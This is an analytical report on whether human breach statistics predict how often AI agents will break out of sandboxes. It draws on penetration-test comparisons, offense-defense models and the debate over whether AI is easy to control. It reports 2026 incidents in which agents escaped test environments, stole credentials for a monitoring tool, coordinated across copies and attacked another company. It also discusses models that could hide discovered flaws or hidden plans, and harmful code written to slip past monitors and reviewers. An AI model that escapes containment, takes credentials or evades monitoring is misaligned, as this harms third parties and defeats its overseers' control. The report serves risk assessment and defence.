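Better routine security maintenance would also not have been enough to stop OpenAI's agents, because they found new flaws in a service their tests depended on. OpenAI has since removed that service from the research environment and now runs all work there in small virtual machines. It acknowledged in July that its stricter controls would slow research.

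## Whether data on human attackers extends to machine attackers

The incidents of 2026 are too few to give a base rate for AI agents, so an AI developer who wants one still has to use data on human attackers. But a breach rate depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. A vault may go unrobbed for twenty years because it has a thick door, because few thieves can open vaults, or because it is empty. Only the door would stop a skilled thief who did not care about money.

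### What goes into a human breach rate

The number of breaches in a year is roughly the number of attackers who pick a target, times the hours each of them spends, times the chance of success per hour. All three can change when the attacker is a capable AI inside an enclosure:

| Factor | Human attackers | Capable AI in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Varies widely | At least professional, and the same in every copy |
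| Hours of effort | Limited by wages, sleep and patience | Limited by the computing the developer allows |
| Cost per attempt | Mostly labour | Computing, which the developer pays for |
| Parallel copies | Usually a small team | Possibly thousands |
| Fear of punishment | Prison or a lost job | None, unless training has produced something like it |
| Inside knowledge | Usually little at first | Public code and manuals, sometimes the developer's own code |
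| Starting position | Usually outside | Already running programs inside |
| Motive | Money, spying, curiosity | Usually none, sometimes a task it cannot finish otherwise |

Most of these differences would raise the rate, but motive mostly lowers it. Nearly everyone in the human record was trying to break in, while most agents have a task they can finish without going near the barrier. This is probably part of why harmful runs were so rare in Anthropic's records. Human attackers also decide separately, whereas if a developer gives the same impossible task to 1,000 copies of a model, they may all acquire a reason to break out at the same time.

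Fear of punishment deters some people from attacking and makes those who do attack work quietly, which is one reason defenders can take weeks to find them. An AI agent without that fear may attack more readily but be easier to catch.

An AI starts inside the developer's systems, so the most relevant human data comes from people who also started inside, such as internal penetration testers. An AI may have more information than those testers did. Its training data probably included the source code of popular open-source sandboxes, and if it works on the developer's own software, it may have as much information about the network as an employee does.

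### Attacks that do not pay

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many are careless. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, offer an economic explanation. Someone who attacks millions of people has to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, so an attack has to be profitable on average. Security advice usually assumes instead that an attacker will find a user's weakest defence, and that the user is only as safe as that defence.

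One of their examples is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Such accounts exist, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack of this kind pays only if

share of targets where it works × gain per success > cost per target

Suppose knowing the name of a person's dog opens one account in 1,000, each opened account yields $2,000, and finding a name costs $5 in labor. An attack on a million people would bring in $2 million and cost $5 million, so nobody does it. If a program can find the names for 50 cents each, the cost falls to $500,000 and the attack makes a profit of $1.5 million. Attackers then empty a thousand accounts that had been safe for years, even though neither their skill nor the accounts' security has changed.

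Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. The first kind reaches vastly more people. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley told a conference that when rewards grow faster than costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible." The second kind makes sense only against victims who are visibly much richer than average. An AI agent that can study each victim and write a convincing message for a few cents would move many attacks from the second kind towards the first.

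This argument applies less directly to an AI enclosure than to bank customers. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings and objects only to doing so against mass crime. An enclosure for a capable AI is a high-assurance setting. The agent inside has one target, does not need to make a profit, and uses computing that the developer has already paid for, so the enclosure lacks the protection that ordinary users get when attacking them is unprofitable.

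Florêncio and Herley's result matters more for how we interpret clean records. Many systems have never been breached because breaking into them was not worth anyone's time, and an agent that escapes its enclosure may attack such a system for reasons unrelated to money. In the test where a fictional target shared its web address with a real company, the company became a target without anyone judging it worth robbing.

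Lack of skill, rather than cost, sometimes holds attackers back. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves and destroy data. They think the main obstacle is skill, because a worm needs an unusually powerful exploit that works on common software without any action by the victim. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published such exploits, which the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

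The 2017 worms were close to a natural experiment, because they needed only the exploits and no new group of willing attackers. A base rate from the quiet years before 2017 would have been badly wrong within weeks. Halstead and Righetti also asked a panel of security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits in three months. The panel's median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the scenario concerns people using AI, not AI acting alone. Still, the result suggests that a low rate of human attacks may depend on a shortage of one thing attackers need, such as exploits.

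### Measuring security by effort

Engineers usually measure reliability in time, such as the average number of hours before a machine fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) argued that time is the wrong unit for deliberate attacks, because even a very weak system can run forever without a breach if nobody attacks it. The paper proposed measuring attackers' effort instead, which could include money, working time, experience and preparation on a different system.

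If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of a system is the chance that it withstands a given effort e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

Forecasting how many years a system will go without a breach requires knowing both how much effort a breach takes and how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to keep these two questions separate. The first is mostly about the system, and the second is about the people around it. Most breach statistics mix the two, which makes a figure such as breaches per year hard to apply to a new kind of attacker.

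In the simplest version, attackers are equally skilled and independent and succeed at random. The chance that the system withstands all of them then depends only on their total effort:

R = e^(−total effort ÷ mean effort to breach)

Here e is the mathematical constant, not an amount of effort. Suppose that a barrier costs an expert 1,000 days on average to break. If 1,000 equally skilled, independent copies of an AI attack it at an expert's pace, they put in 1,000 days of effort every day, so the first breach comes after about one day. If all the copies try the same things in the same order, 999 of them add nothing, and the breach takes about 1,000 days, as it would with a single copy. Real copies will be somewhere in between:

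| Number of independent attackers that 1,000 copies are worth | Average time to first breach | Chance of a breach within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 0.7% |
| 10 | 100 days | 7% |
| 100 | 10 days | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 99.9% |

If a developer knows exactly how skilled its model is but not how much the model's copies differ from one another, its estimate of the time to a breach could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

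Copies that cooperate may do even better than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a failed attempt still has value, since someone who has ruled out half of the possible passwords could sell that knowledge to another attacker. On a lock with 1,000 settings, 1,000 copies that each try one setting at random have a 63% chance of opening it. If they agree to each try a different setting, they are certain to open it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did share what they found.

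Other complications make the copies less dangerous. The formula treats 1,000 attackers working for a day as equal to one attacker working for 1,000 days, and Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable. An exploit may take months of work in which each step depends on the last, and extra copies cannot do those steps at the same time. A barrier may also have no flaws, in which case R(e) never falls to zero, however large the effort. If there is a 20% chance that a small enclosure is free of usable flaws, a million copies can raise the chance of a breach to at most 80%.

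The average time to break a barrier can also understate the chance of an early breach, because attackers usually try their best ideas first. Suppose that half of all barriers take an average of ten days to break and the other half take 1,990. The mean is still 1,000 days, but an attacker has about a 32% chance of breaking a randomly chosen barrier within ten days, compared with 1% if every barrier had the same 1,000-day average. Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who comes to understand a system may succeed more often over time. Littlewood and colleagues did not know which effect was stronger and suggested experiments in which volunteers attack a real system. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward.

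Effort is much easier to measure for machines than for people. Nobody knows how many hours criminals spent attacking a bank last year, but an AI developer can count every token its agents produced. A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers measure a model's work.

### Tests of people against machines

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues ran this comparison on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws for about ten hours, and gave the same task to several AI agents. One agent was their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate component checks the findings. The professionals and the agents all started with an ordinary student's access.

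Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how difficult it was to detect and exploit.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
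| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an earlier research agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. This result depends little on the scoring formula, because the same version came second when ranked on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But the target was easier than a defended network, because the university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues also warn that their sample was too small for proper statistical tests, and that most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

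The three agents in the table that ran on GPT-5 alone scored 53.2, 38.6 and 19.4, so the software around a model can make an almost threefold difference to its score. A poor result in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Two other agents refused the task outright, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without any refusals. A model's reluctance to attack may therefore also depend on the software around it.

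The headline figures overstate ARTEMIS's cost advantage. With GPT-5, it cost $18.21 an hour, against about $60 for an average American tester, but it placed only seventh overall. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, the second-placed version cost about $66 per valid finding, compared with $30 for the cheaper version and about $87 for a professional at the average wage. A threefold saving would make some unprofitable attacks worthwhile, but attacks would still be far from free.

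The professionals' results also show how much a group of attackers gains from variety among its members. Together they made 69 valid reports covering 49 different flaws, nearly four times as many as the best of them found alone. Most of the flaws were each reported by only one or two people. Counting the different flaws found across ten runs of ARTEMIS would help show how many independent attackers ten copies are equivalent to, but Lin and colleagues ran each version only once.

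People and machines also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers could not open its page. So a network that has passed many tests by people may still have flaws that a machine would find quickly.

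AISI also tests models on simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 consecutive steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines, and the agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

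| Model | Complete runs out of 10 | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2, later 3 | April and May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | May 2026 |

No model had completed the first simulated network before April. Mythos Preview completed 22 of its 32 steps on average, according to AISI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts. With only ten runs each, the rise from three completions to six on the first network could be due to chance. The 20-hour figure for people is an estimate, not the result of a race, so this is a weaker comparison with people than the university study. AISI describes the networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside.

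At these success rates, and with AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, the first version of Mythos Preview used at most about 330 million tokens per complete attack, and the newer version at most about 170 million. The chance of success on a single run also matters less when runs are cheap. If each run has an independent 30% chance, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one complete attack. AISI found that success was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced better results.

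In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that models could often escape test containers in which the researchers had planted known flaws. They later found that Mythos Preview had saturated the public version of the test.

### Human rates as a floor

One view is that machines will break through barriers at least as often as people have, because they match people's skill and can operate at a larger scale. Tests support the claim about skill. In 2025 an agent outscored most professionals on a real network, and in 2026 models completed an attack that would take an expert days. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

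The effect of scale is less certain. An agent can work longer than a person, and a developer can run thousands of copies, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the copies' attacks vary. Without one, 1,000 copies might be equivalent to anything from one expert to 1,000. Even one tireless expert is as capable as the human attackers in the breach records, so those records still give a lower bound on what the copies could do.

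Models are harder to compare with the best human attackers. ARTEMIS did not beat the top professional, and neither test involved the kind of hypervisor that only a handful of researchers have ever escaped. A model could match an ordinary penetration tester and still be much worse than those researchers, so human rates from contests between specialists are a lower bound on a model's rate only if the model has shown specialist skill.

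Human breach rates are a plausible lower bound only on how often a capable AI succeeds when it makes a serious attempt on a barrier that nobody has strengthened. They are not a lower bound on breaches per year or per run. Most agents never attack anything, so a developer may well see fewer breaches per run than a company sees per hacker.

### Human rates as a ceiling

Defenders may strengthen the barriers, because they can use the same AI tools as attackers. They may even gain more from these tools, because fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. On this view, breach rates for human attackers come from a time when defenders lacked the resources to search thoroughly for flaws, and future rates will be lower.

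In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. They ask how success changes when both investments grow but the ratio between them stays the same. In their models of invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, such growth helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

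They illustrate the reason with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, but doubling its length closes the border completely. The attacker profits from gaps in the defense when investment is low, but few gaps remain when it is high.

Anderson's example of random searching shows the same pattern for software when both sides increase their efforts together. The table applies it to a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on each side. One unit of effort finds each flaw once on average.

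| Effort by each side | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 63% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

As searching gets easier, attackers and defenders both move down the table. The effect on security depends on where they start, and the surge of newly discovered flaws in 2026 suggests that large programs were still near the top. For those programs, better tools on both sides may increase the danger before reducing it. A program with a single flaw is much safer, because the chance in the right-hand column never exceeds 25% at any level of effort. Defenders of small programs therefore face less danger in the middle rows and can get past them sooner.

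The improvement also depends on defenders doing the work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which compares growing investments on both sides and so gives no reason to expect improvement for an organisation that invests nothing. Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and Anthropic has reported a backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software.

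Halstead and Righetti also asked their panel about giving trusted defenders a new model four months before everyone else. The median answer was that it would reduce the risk, but several panelists doubted that four months was long enough. In practice, the lead over other developers' models was shorter. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that the head start promised to defenders in April was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

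An AI developer's own enclosure avoids some of these problems. The developer has each new model before anyone outside does and can install a fix the same day. It also decides how much computing goes into testing the enclosure and, unlike a defender facing outside attackers, how much the agents inside may use. But the best available tester may be the model that the enclosure is meant to hold. A model trying to escape could leave the flaws it found out of its reports, so the developer would need other testers of similar skill.

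Human rates could therefore be a ceiling for a small enclosure whose developer tests it heavily and repairs it quickly. Nothing in the evidence of 2026 suggests that they are a ceiling for ordinary company networks or large commercial programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the balance between attack and defense may shift unpredictably, because a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side is ahead overall, since "balance" can refer to the ease of attacks, the damage they do or the temptation to launch them. Ease of attack is the relevant meaning for an enclosure.

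### Different attackers, different data

The remaining view is that rates from human attackers do not apply to machines at all, because the attacks have different causes. A criminal picks targets by what they are worth, weighs the risk of arrest and moves on when an attack stops paying. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. If OpenAI had removed those tasks, the attack might not have happened, and nobody could have predicted that difference from statistics about criminals.

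There is good reason to discard any figure on human attackers that depends on how often they choose to attack, such as breaches per company per year, exploited zero-days per year and the share of disclosed flaws that criminals use. These figures reflect the market for stolen data and the budgets of spy agencies as much as the strength of software.

The differences between human and machine attackers don't justify discarding all the data on people. A flaw in a hypervisor is the same whether a person or a machine looks for it, and so far machines have often broken in using the same methods as people. Lin and colleagues found that ARTEMIS followed much the same routine as the professionals, and the agents in the 2026 incidents relied heavily on weak passwords and exposed login details. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues proposed separating how often attackers try from how much skilled effort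 a barrier withstands. The rate of attempts has to be estimated from data about AI agents, but data about people can still provide at least a rough estimate of the effort a barrier withstands.

The most useful human figures come from attackers who were skilled, had a definite goal, started inside the system and recorded their hours. The red team that attacked DARPA's rebuilt helicopter comes close, but the hours it spent inside are not public. A developer that uses such a figure should treat it as the effort of one expert and allow for the number of copies it runs. If a barrier withstood 1,000 expert days of attack and the developer runs 1,000 agents, it should assume at most about a day of protection until it has measured how differently those agents attack.

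## Whether AI safeguards belong with the systems in the record

Breach records can predict little about an AI developer's safeguards if those safeguards differ greatly from the ones people have broken. AI researchers have argued for years about how much they differ. Some regard computer security as the best available guide to safeguarding AI, while others think the comparison is misleading because a developer has so much power over its own model.

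### An opponent that looks for the exception

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue, according to *IABIED Book Review*, that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. To support this, they compare making such an AI safe to computer security, where a defence can handle nearly every case and still fail because an intelligent opponent looks for the exception.

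An AI system can get around a safeguard without being hostile. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that a system smarter than its designers may find ways to pursue its goal that they did not foresee. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage and forbids it to delete customer records. The agent could move the records to a server that wipes itself every night without breaking that rule. An agent that picked actions at random would hardly ever do this, but one that is good at finding easy solutions might do it straight away.

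Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also argue that making a human-level AI safe is much the same problem as making a particular person safe, and that thousands of years of law, education, religion and punishment have not solved it. They limit their strongest claim to general AI. They consider failures of systems built for one task no more serious than ordinary security failures. They also doubt that developers could test a superintelligent system the way software companies test a nearly finished product, by giving it to users and waiting for complaints.

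Some AI safeguards resemble the systems in the record because developers add them to an existing model and correct failures as they come up. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, to internet routing, where engineers also had to add security to a system that already existed. It also compares the search for prompts that defeat this training to the search for zero-days. "It's never possible to patch every hole," says Bo Li, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*

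### A developer that trains the possible attacker

An AI developer trains the system that might attack its barriers, whereas a bank cannot choose who tries to rob it. *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), an essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that training the system gives the developer an enormous advantage. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes much of the essay in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

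Belrose and Pope argue that a developer controls everything its model sees. The developer can test the model in a simulated situation, reset its memory and try again, so the model cannot adapt to the experiment. Training also changes the model's internal connections directly. If a model were secretly planning murder, they expect training would take apart the connections behind the plan and reuse them to improve performance. They think each controllable generation of AI can help control the next, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

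Pope had already rejected the security comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argues that attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will, in his view, keep doing so, because the training process does not work against it. He also thinks machine learning is too unlike security engineering for intuitions to carry over. For example, engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, but swapping two steps in an encryption system may ruin it.

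Belrose and Pope also use people as evidence, but reach the opposite conclusion from Yampolskiy and Spellchecker. They find it striking that parents and schools produce mostly decent adults with such crude tools. Pope adds that extreme pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but that this doesn't mean everyone has bad values. The two sides use different standards, since most people are safe enough to have as neighbours but not so safe that a bank would give every employee the keys to its vault.

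*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies less on training. It distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. Their methods of control include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, formal verification, and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that sorts expense claims can't leak a customer database that its account can't open, even if it tries.

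Narayanan and Kapoor draw on established security methods, least privilege and formal verification, rather than rejecting the field. They argue that these methods work when people use them, and DARPA's rebuilt helicopter supports this. The breach records include many organisations that knew about the methods but applied them badly or not at all.

### Good values and strong barriers

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides discussing different kinds of protection. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates failures without malice, such as bugs and badly chosen objectives, from deliberate attacks. In its example, two people exchanging messages can catch accidental errors with an ordinary checksum. A forger could alter the message and compute a new checksum, so to detect deliberate tampering they can attach a code computed with a secret key that only they share.

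Pope writes mostly about training an AI to have good values, where there may be nobody trying to forge anything. A safeguard, as this report uses the term, has to work even if the AI tries to do harm, so it needs to be more like the code with the secret key. Pope accepts that a sufficiently bad training failure would produce an adversary. His argument is therefore mainly about how often a barrier will be attacked, and it gives little reason to expect the barrier to hold under attack.

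Suppose that good training keeps 99% of new models from ever attacking their enclosure, and that the enclosure stops half of those that do attack. The chance that a new model breaks out is then 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. If every model attacked, it would be 50%, so good training cuts the risk by a factor of 100. Over 20 new models, the chance of at least one breakout is still about 10%. The calculation assumes that a model with bad values is no better than others at getting past the enclosure, but a model that could hide a plan throughout training might well be better at it.

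Pope's 99% is also a probability for a whole model, so if a million copies are running, he would expect a 99% chance that all of them have good values and a 1% chance that none do. In the 2026 tests, however, the same model behaved well in some runs and badly in others. If a model goes wrong in 1% of its runs, a million runs will contain about 10,000 bad ones.

Pope's evidence is now out of date. In 2023, he could say that users tried to defeat ChatGPT's restrictions and ChatGPT did not. By July 2026, agents had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked another company. They had been told to hack as part of the test, so the incident doesn't establish that models with ordinary tasks will do the same. But it refutes any claim that the adversary is always a person.

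### How much control developers really have

A developer can, in principle, choose everything a model sees, as Belrose and Pope say, but agents are useful largely because they read websites, emails and other people's code. Rescorla considers an AI system's behaviour untrustworthy whenever the system takes in third-party material. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also read tens of thousands of messages from one another, which OpenAI had not chosen and did not know about at the time. Byrnes adds that controlling what a mind sees does not control what it works out, since a person can discover something important while lying in bed and staring into space.

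Reading a model's internal numbers is also very different from understanding them. Soares makes this point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, where he says researchers could probably work out what happens inside these models. He finds that hopeful but thinks the work is too slow. Byrnes compares models with the Linux kernel. If the kernel reliably does something odd, its programmers can often explain it within minutes. If a language model reliably answers "apple", he thinks a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades. A commenter on his post guessed less than a decade, which is still far slower than for Linux.

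The software in the breach records was generally easier to understand than a modern AI model, and it still failed often. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's trained restraint. The same argument doesn't apply to a sandbox, because a sandbox is ordinary code that people can read and sometimes prove correct.

Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about whether training would remove a secret plan. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He adds that an AI that keeps learning during use would no longer be the system its developer tested. Belrose replies that developers can include such learning in their experiments. She also says her argument is not limited to today's language models, because it requires only a training method that adjusts the model's insides directly. Her reply answers the point about testing better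 than the point about hidden plans. Anthropic takes the risk of hidden plans seriously enough that it tries not to train on its models' written reasoning.

Least privilege is the most convincing of the proposed controls because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. It is easy to apply to the expense agent but much harder with a programming agent. Rescorla notes that some tools let an agent run any command on a computer with all of the user's privileges, and that this makes it very hard to reason about whether a tool is safe. A developer can narrow those privileges, but each restriction rules out some work that a customer may want.

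### Which defended systems get into the record

A system appears in breach records only if someone attacks it and someone reports the result. Attackers and researchers prefer systems that many people use, that they can reach, or that hold something valuable, so the records contain a lot of commercial software and very few small, specialised systems. Penetration tests are similarly biased by who orders them and which results the testers publish.

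Suppose there are 900 ordinary barriers and 100 strong ones, and that skilled teams break half of the ordinary barriers they attack but only 1% of the strong ones. If they attack 200 ordinary barriers and two strong ones, they will break about 100 of the 202, and the failure rate in the record will be about 50%. That rate is correct for ordinary barriers but about 50 times too high for strong ones.

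A fairer sample would hardly help, because a developer needs to know which group its own barrier belongs to. If the teams attacked all 1,000 barriers, the overall rate would be about 45%, which is still badly wrong for the strong ones.

The barriers that failed in 2026, a flawed package service and test environments with open internet connections, were ordinary systems like those in the breach records. Critics are right that these records provide little evidence about a small enclosure with a verified kernel, but nobody has reported that any of the organisations involved was using one. A developer can build safeguards unlike these ordinary systems, but it should be able to explain how they differ.

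The selection can also hide failures. Government agencies keep many results secret, and a company may never learn that someone broke into an obscure system. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker overstate the record when they claim that every past attempt at security has failed, since Lockdown Mode has no publicly known break so far.

### Learning from failures

Commercial software improved largely because attackers broke it and its makers then fixed it. People who stress the danger of AI doubt that this can continue with capable AI. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* holds that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal, and Soares writes that developers will not be able to "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". If they are right, AI safeguards belong with the worst systems in the record, the new ones that nobody has yet repaired.

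The 2026 incidents are some evidence against this. Agents escaped, people found out, and the companies changed their systems, much as software makers do after a breach. Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that these were not the really dangerous tries. The disagreement is then about how much of what developers learn from weak systems still applies to strong ones.

Suppose a barrier would fail half the time against a dangerous AI, and each lesson that carries over from an earlier failure halves that chance. If developers learn five lessons from weaker systems and all five carry over, the chance of failure falls to about 1.6%. If only two carry over, it falls to 12.5%. Lessons about weak passwords and open connections should carry over, because fixing these weaknesses closes routes that any attacker could use. Lessons about how models behave may not, since a more capable model might detect that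 it is being tested when an earlier one would not have.

Repairs can also fail. OpenAI fixed its package service in early July, and agents escaped again the day after testing resumed. An ordinary software company can survive several failed repairs, but an AI developer can rely on fixing problems after they occur only while its models are weak enough for the next failure to be tolerable.

Belrose and Pope answer that each generation of AI will help control the next. A commenter on Byrnes's post agreed that this works if each generation can make the next one share its aims. It may not work if people can only monitor and restrict each generation well enough to get useful work from it. The commenter imagined models that behave well until their work becomes too hard to check, and then turn against people. Safeguards like those in the breach records only monitor and restrict, so success with one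 generation does not guarantee success with the next.

### Whether the layers fail together

A single breach is usually far less than a catastrophe, though Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat any successful attack by a superintelligent system as a possible one. An AI that leaves its sandbox still has to avoid notice, reach something it can use to do great harm, and keep going when people try to stop it. Agents got out several times in 2026, and the damage was limited. Catastrophe would normally require several layers of protection to fail at once, so the risk depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons.

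Suppose a developer has three layers of safeguards, such as a sandbox, a monitor and a team that can stop the run, and each fails 10% of the time. All three fail together 1 in 1,000 times if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 times if they share one cause.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. Let q be the chance of an event that defeats all three layers, and let r be the chance that each layer fails independently when no such event occurs. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall if q + (1 − q)r = 0.1. The chance that all three fail is

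q + (1 − q)r³

| Chance of a cause that defeats all three layers (q) | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500 |
| 1% | about 1 in 93 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

A shared cause that occurs only 1% of the time makes a total failure about 11 times as likely as if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality, exposed to the same shared cause, would reduce the chance of total failure only from 1.07% to 1.01%. The developer would gain far more by finding and removing the shared cause.

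The 2026 incidents show how one failure can affect several safeguards. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test environments had no internet access, which weakened the containment, the instructions to the models and the later search of the records. At OpenAI, the agents stole credentials for the monitoring tool, so the failure of containment also put the monitoring at risk.

Layers of safeguards are even less likely to fail independently against an intelligent attacker, because the attacker can look for an action that gets past all of them. For example, an AI might write harmful code that looks like an honest mistake to both an automated monitor and a human reviewer.

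A developer can measure some of this dependence by collecting attacks that got through its sandbox in tests and checking how many of them its monitor misses. For example, the sandbox and the monitor might each miss 10% of all attacks. If the monitor also misses 10% of the attacks that got through the sandbox, the two layers look independent, and 1% of all attacks get past both. If it misses 80% of them, 8% of all attacks get past both. Developers seldom report this figure, though it would be more informative than separate success rates for the sandbox and the monitor.

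### Competition and the commitments of 2026

A developer could avoid many of the failures in the record by spending more time and money on its barriers. Byrnes doubts that every developer would, and he would remain pessimistic even if someone found an easy technical solution, because other people might not use it. Some will want a result so badly that they build an AI to pursue it relentlessly, and others will trust a precaution that doesn't work.

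In a Harvard Gazette interview about the July breaches, Harvard computer scientist James Mickens expressed similar doubts about the companies. He said that people have proposed many ways to make models safer, and that a key challenge is getting companies to use them. He thinks the problem needs careful work, which conflicts with the "breakneck speed" at which companies want to move. As recently as 2025, some people dismissed his group's research on preventing sandbox escapes as a defence against science fiction.

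Competition can make a worthwhile safeguard unprofitable. Suppose a stronger enclosure would cost a developer $100 million in delays and reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by two percentage points. The expected benefit is $200 million, more than the enclosure costs, so it is worth building for society as a whole. But if outsiders would bear three-quarters of the damage, the developer's share of the benefit is only $50 million, so it would lose money by building the enclosure. Makers of commercial software face the same incentive, which is one reason to expect AI safeguards to resemble their products.

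Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to slow the adoption of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Slower adoption would give people more time to build good controls around products. It would help less with incidents like those of 2026, because they happened during tests, and limits on adoption may not apply to tests.

The two companies with the best-documented incidents changed their practices afterwards. OpenAI moved the affected research into small virtual machines and adopted its 30-minute rule for alarms, and Anthropic began monitoring hacking tests as they run.

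OpenAI's new time limit, which allows an hour in all, would probably have mattered in July, assuming staff followed it and a pause reached every agent. It would have required staff to pause the test on 19 July at least an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets.

These practices bring the companies closer to the better commercial systems in the record, but not up to the standard of DARPA's rebuilt helicopter. The default expectation of failure should therefore be lower than it was in June, though these changes alone do not justify abandoning it.

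Both companies set these rules themselves and can relax them. Stricter controls slow research, and a competitor without them would not lose that time. If OpenAI published how often its staff paused work under the 30-minute rule and how often they made exceptions, outsiders could see whether staff follow the rule when a deadline is close.
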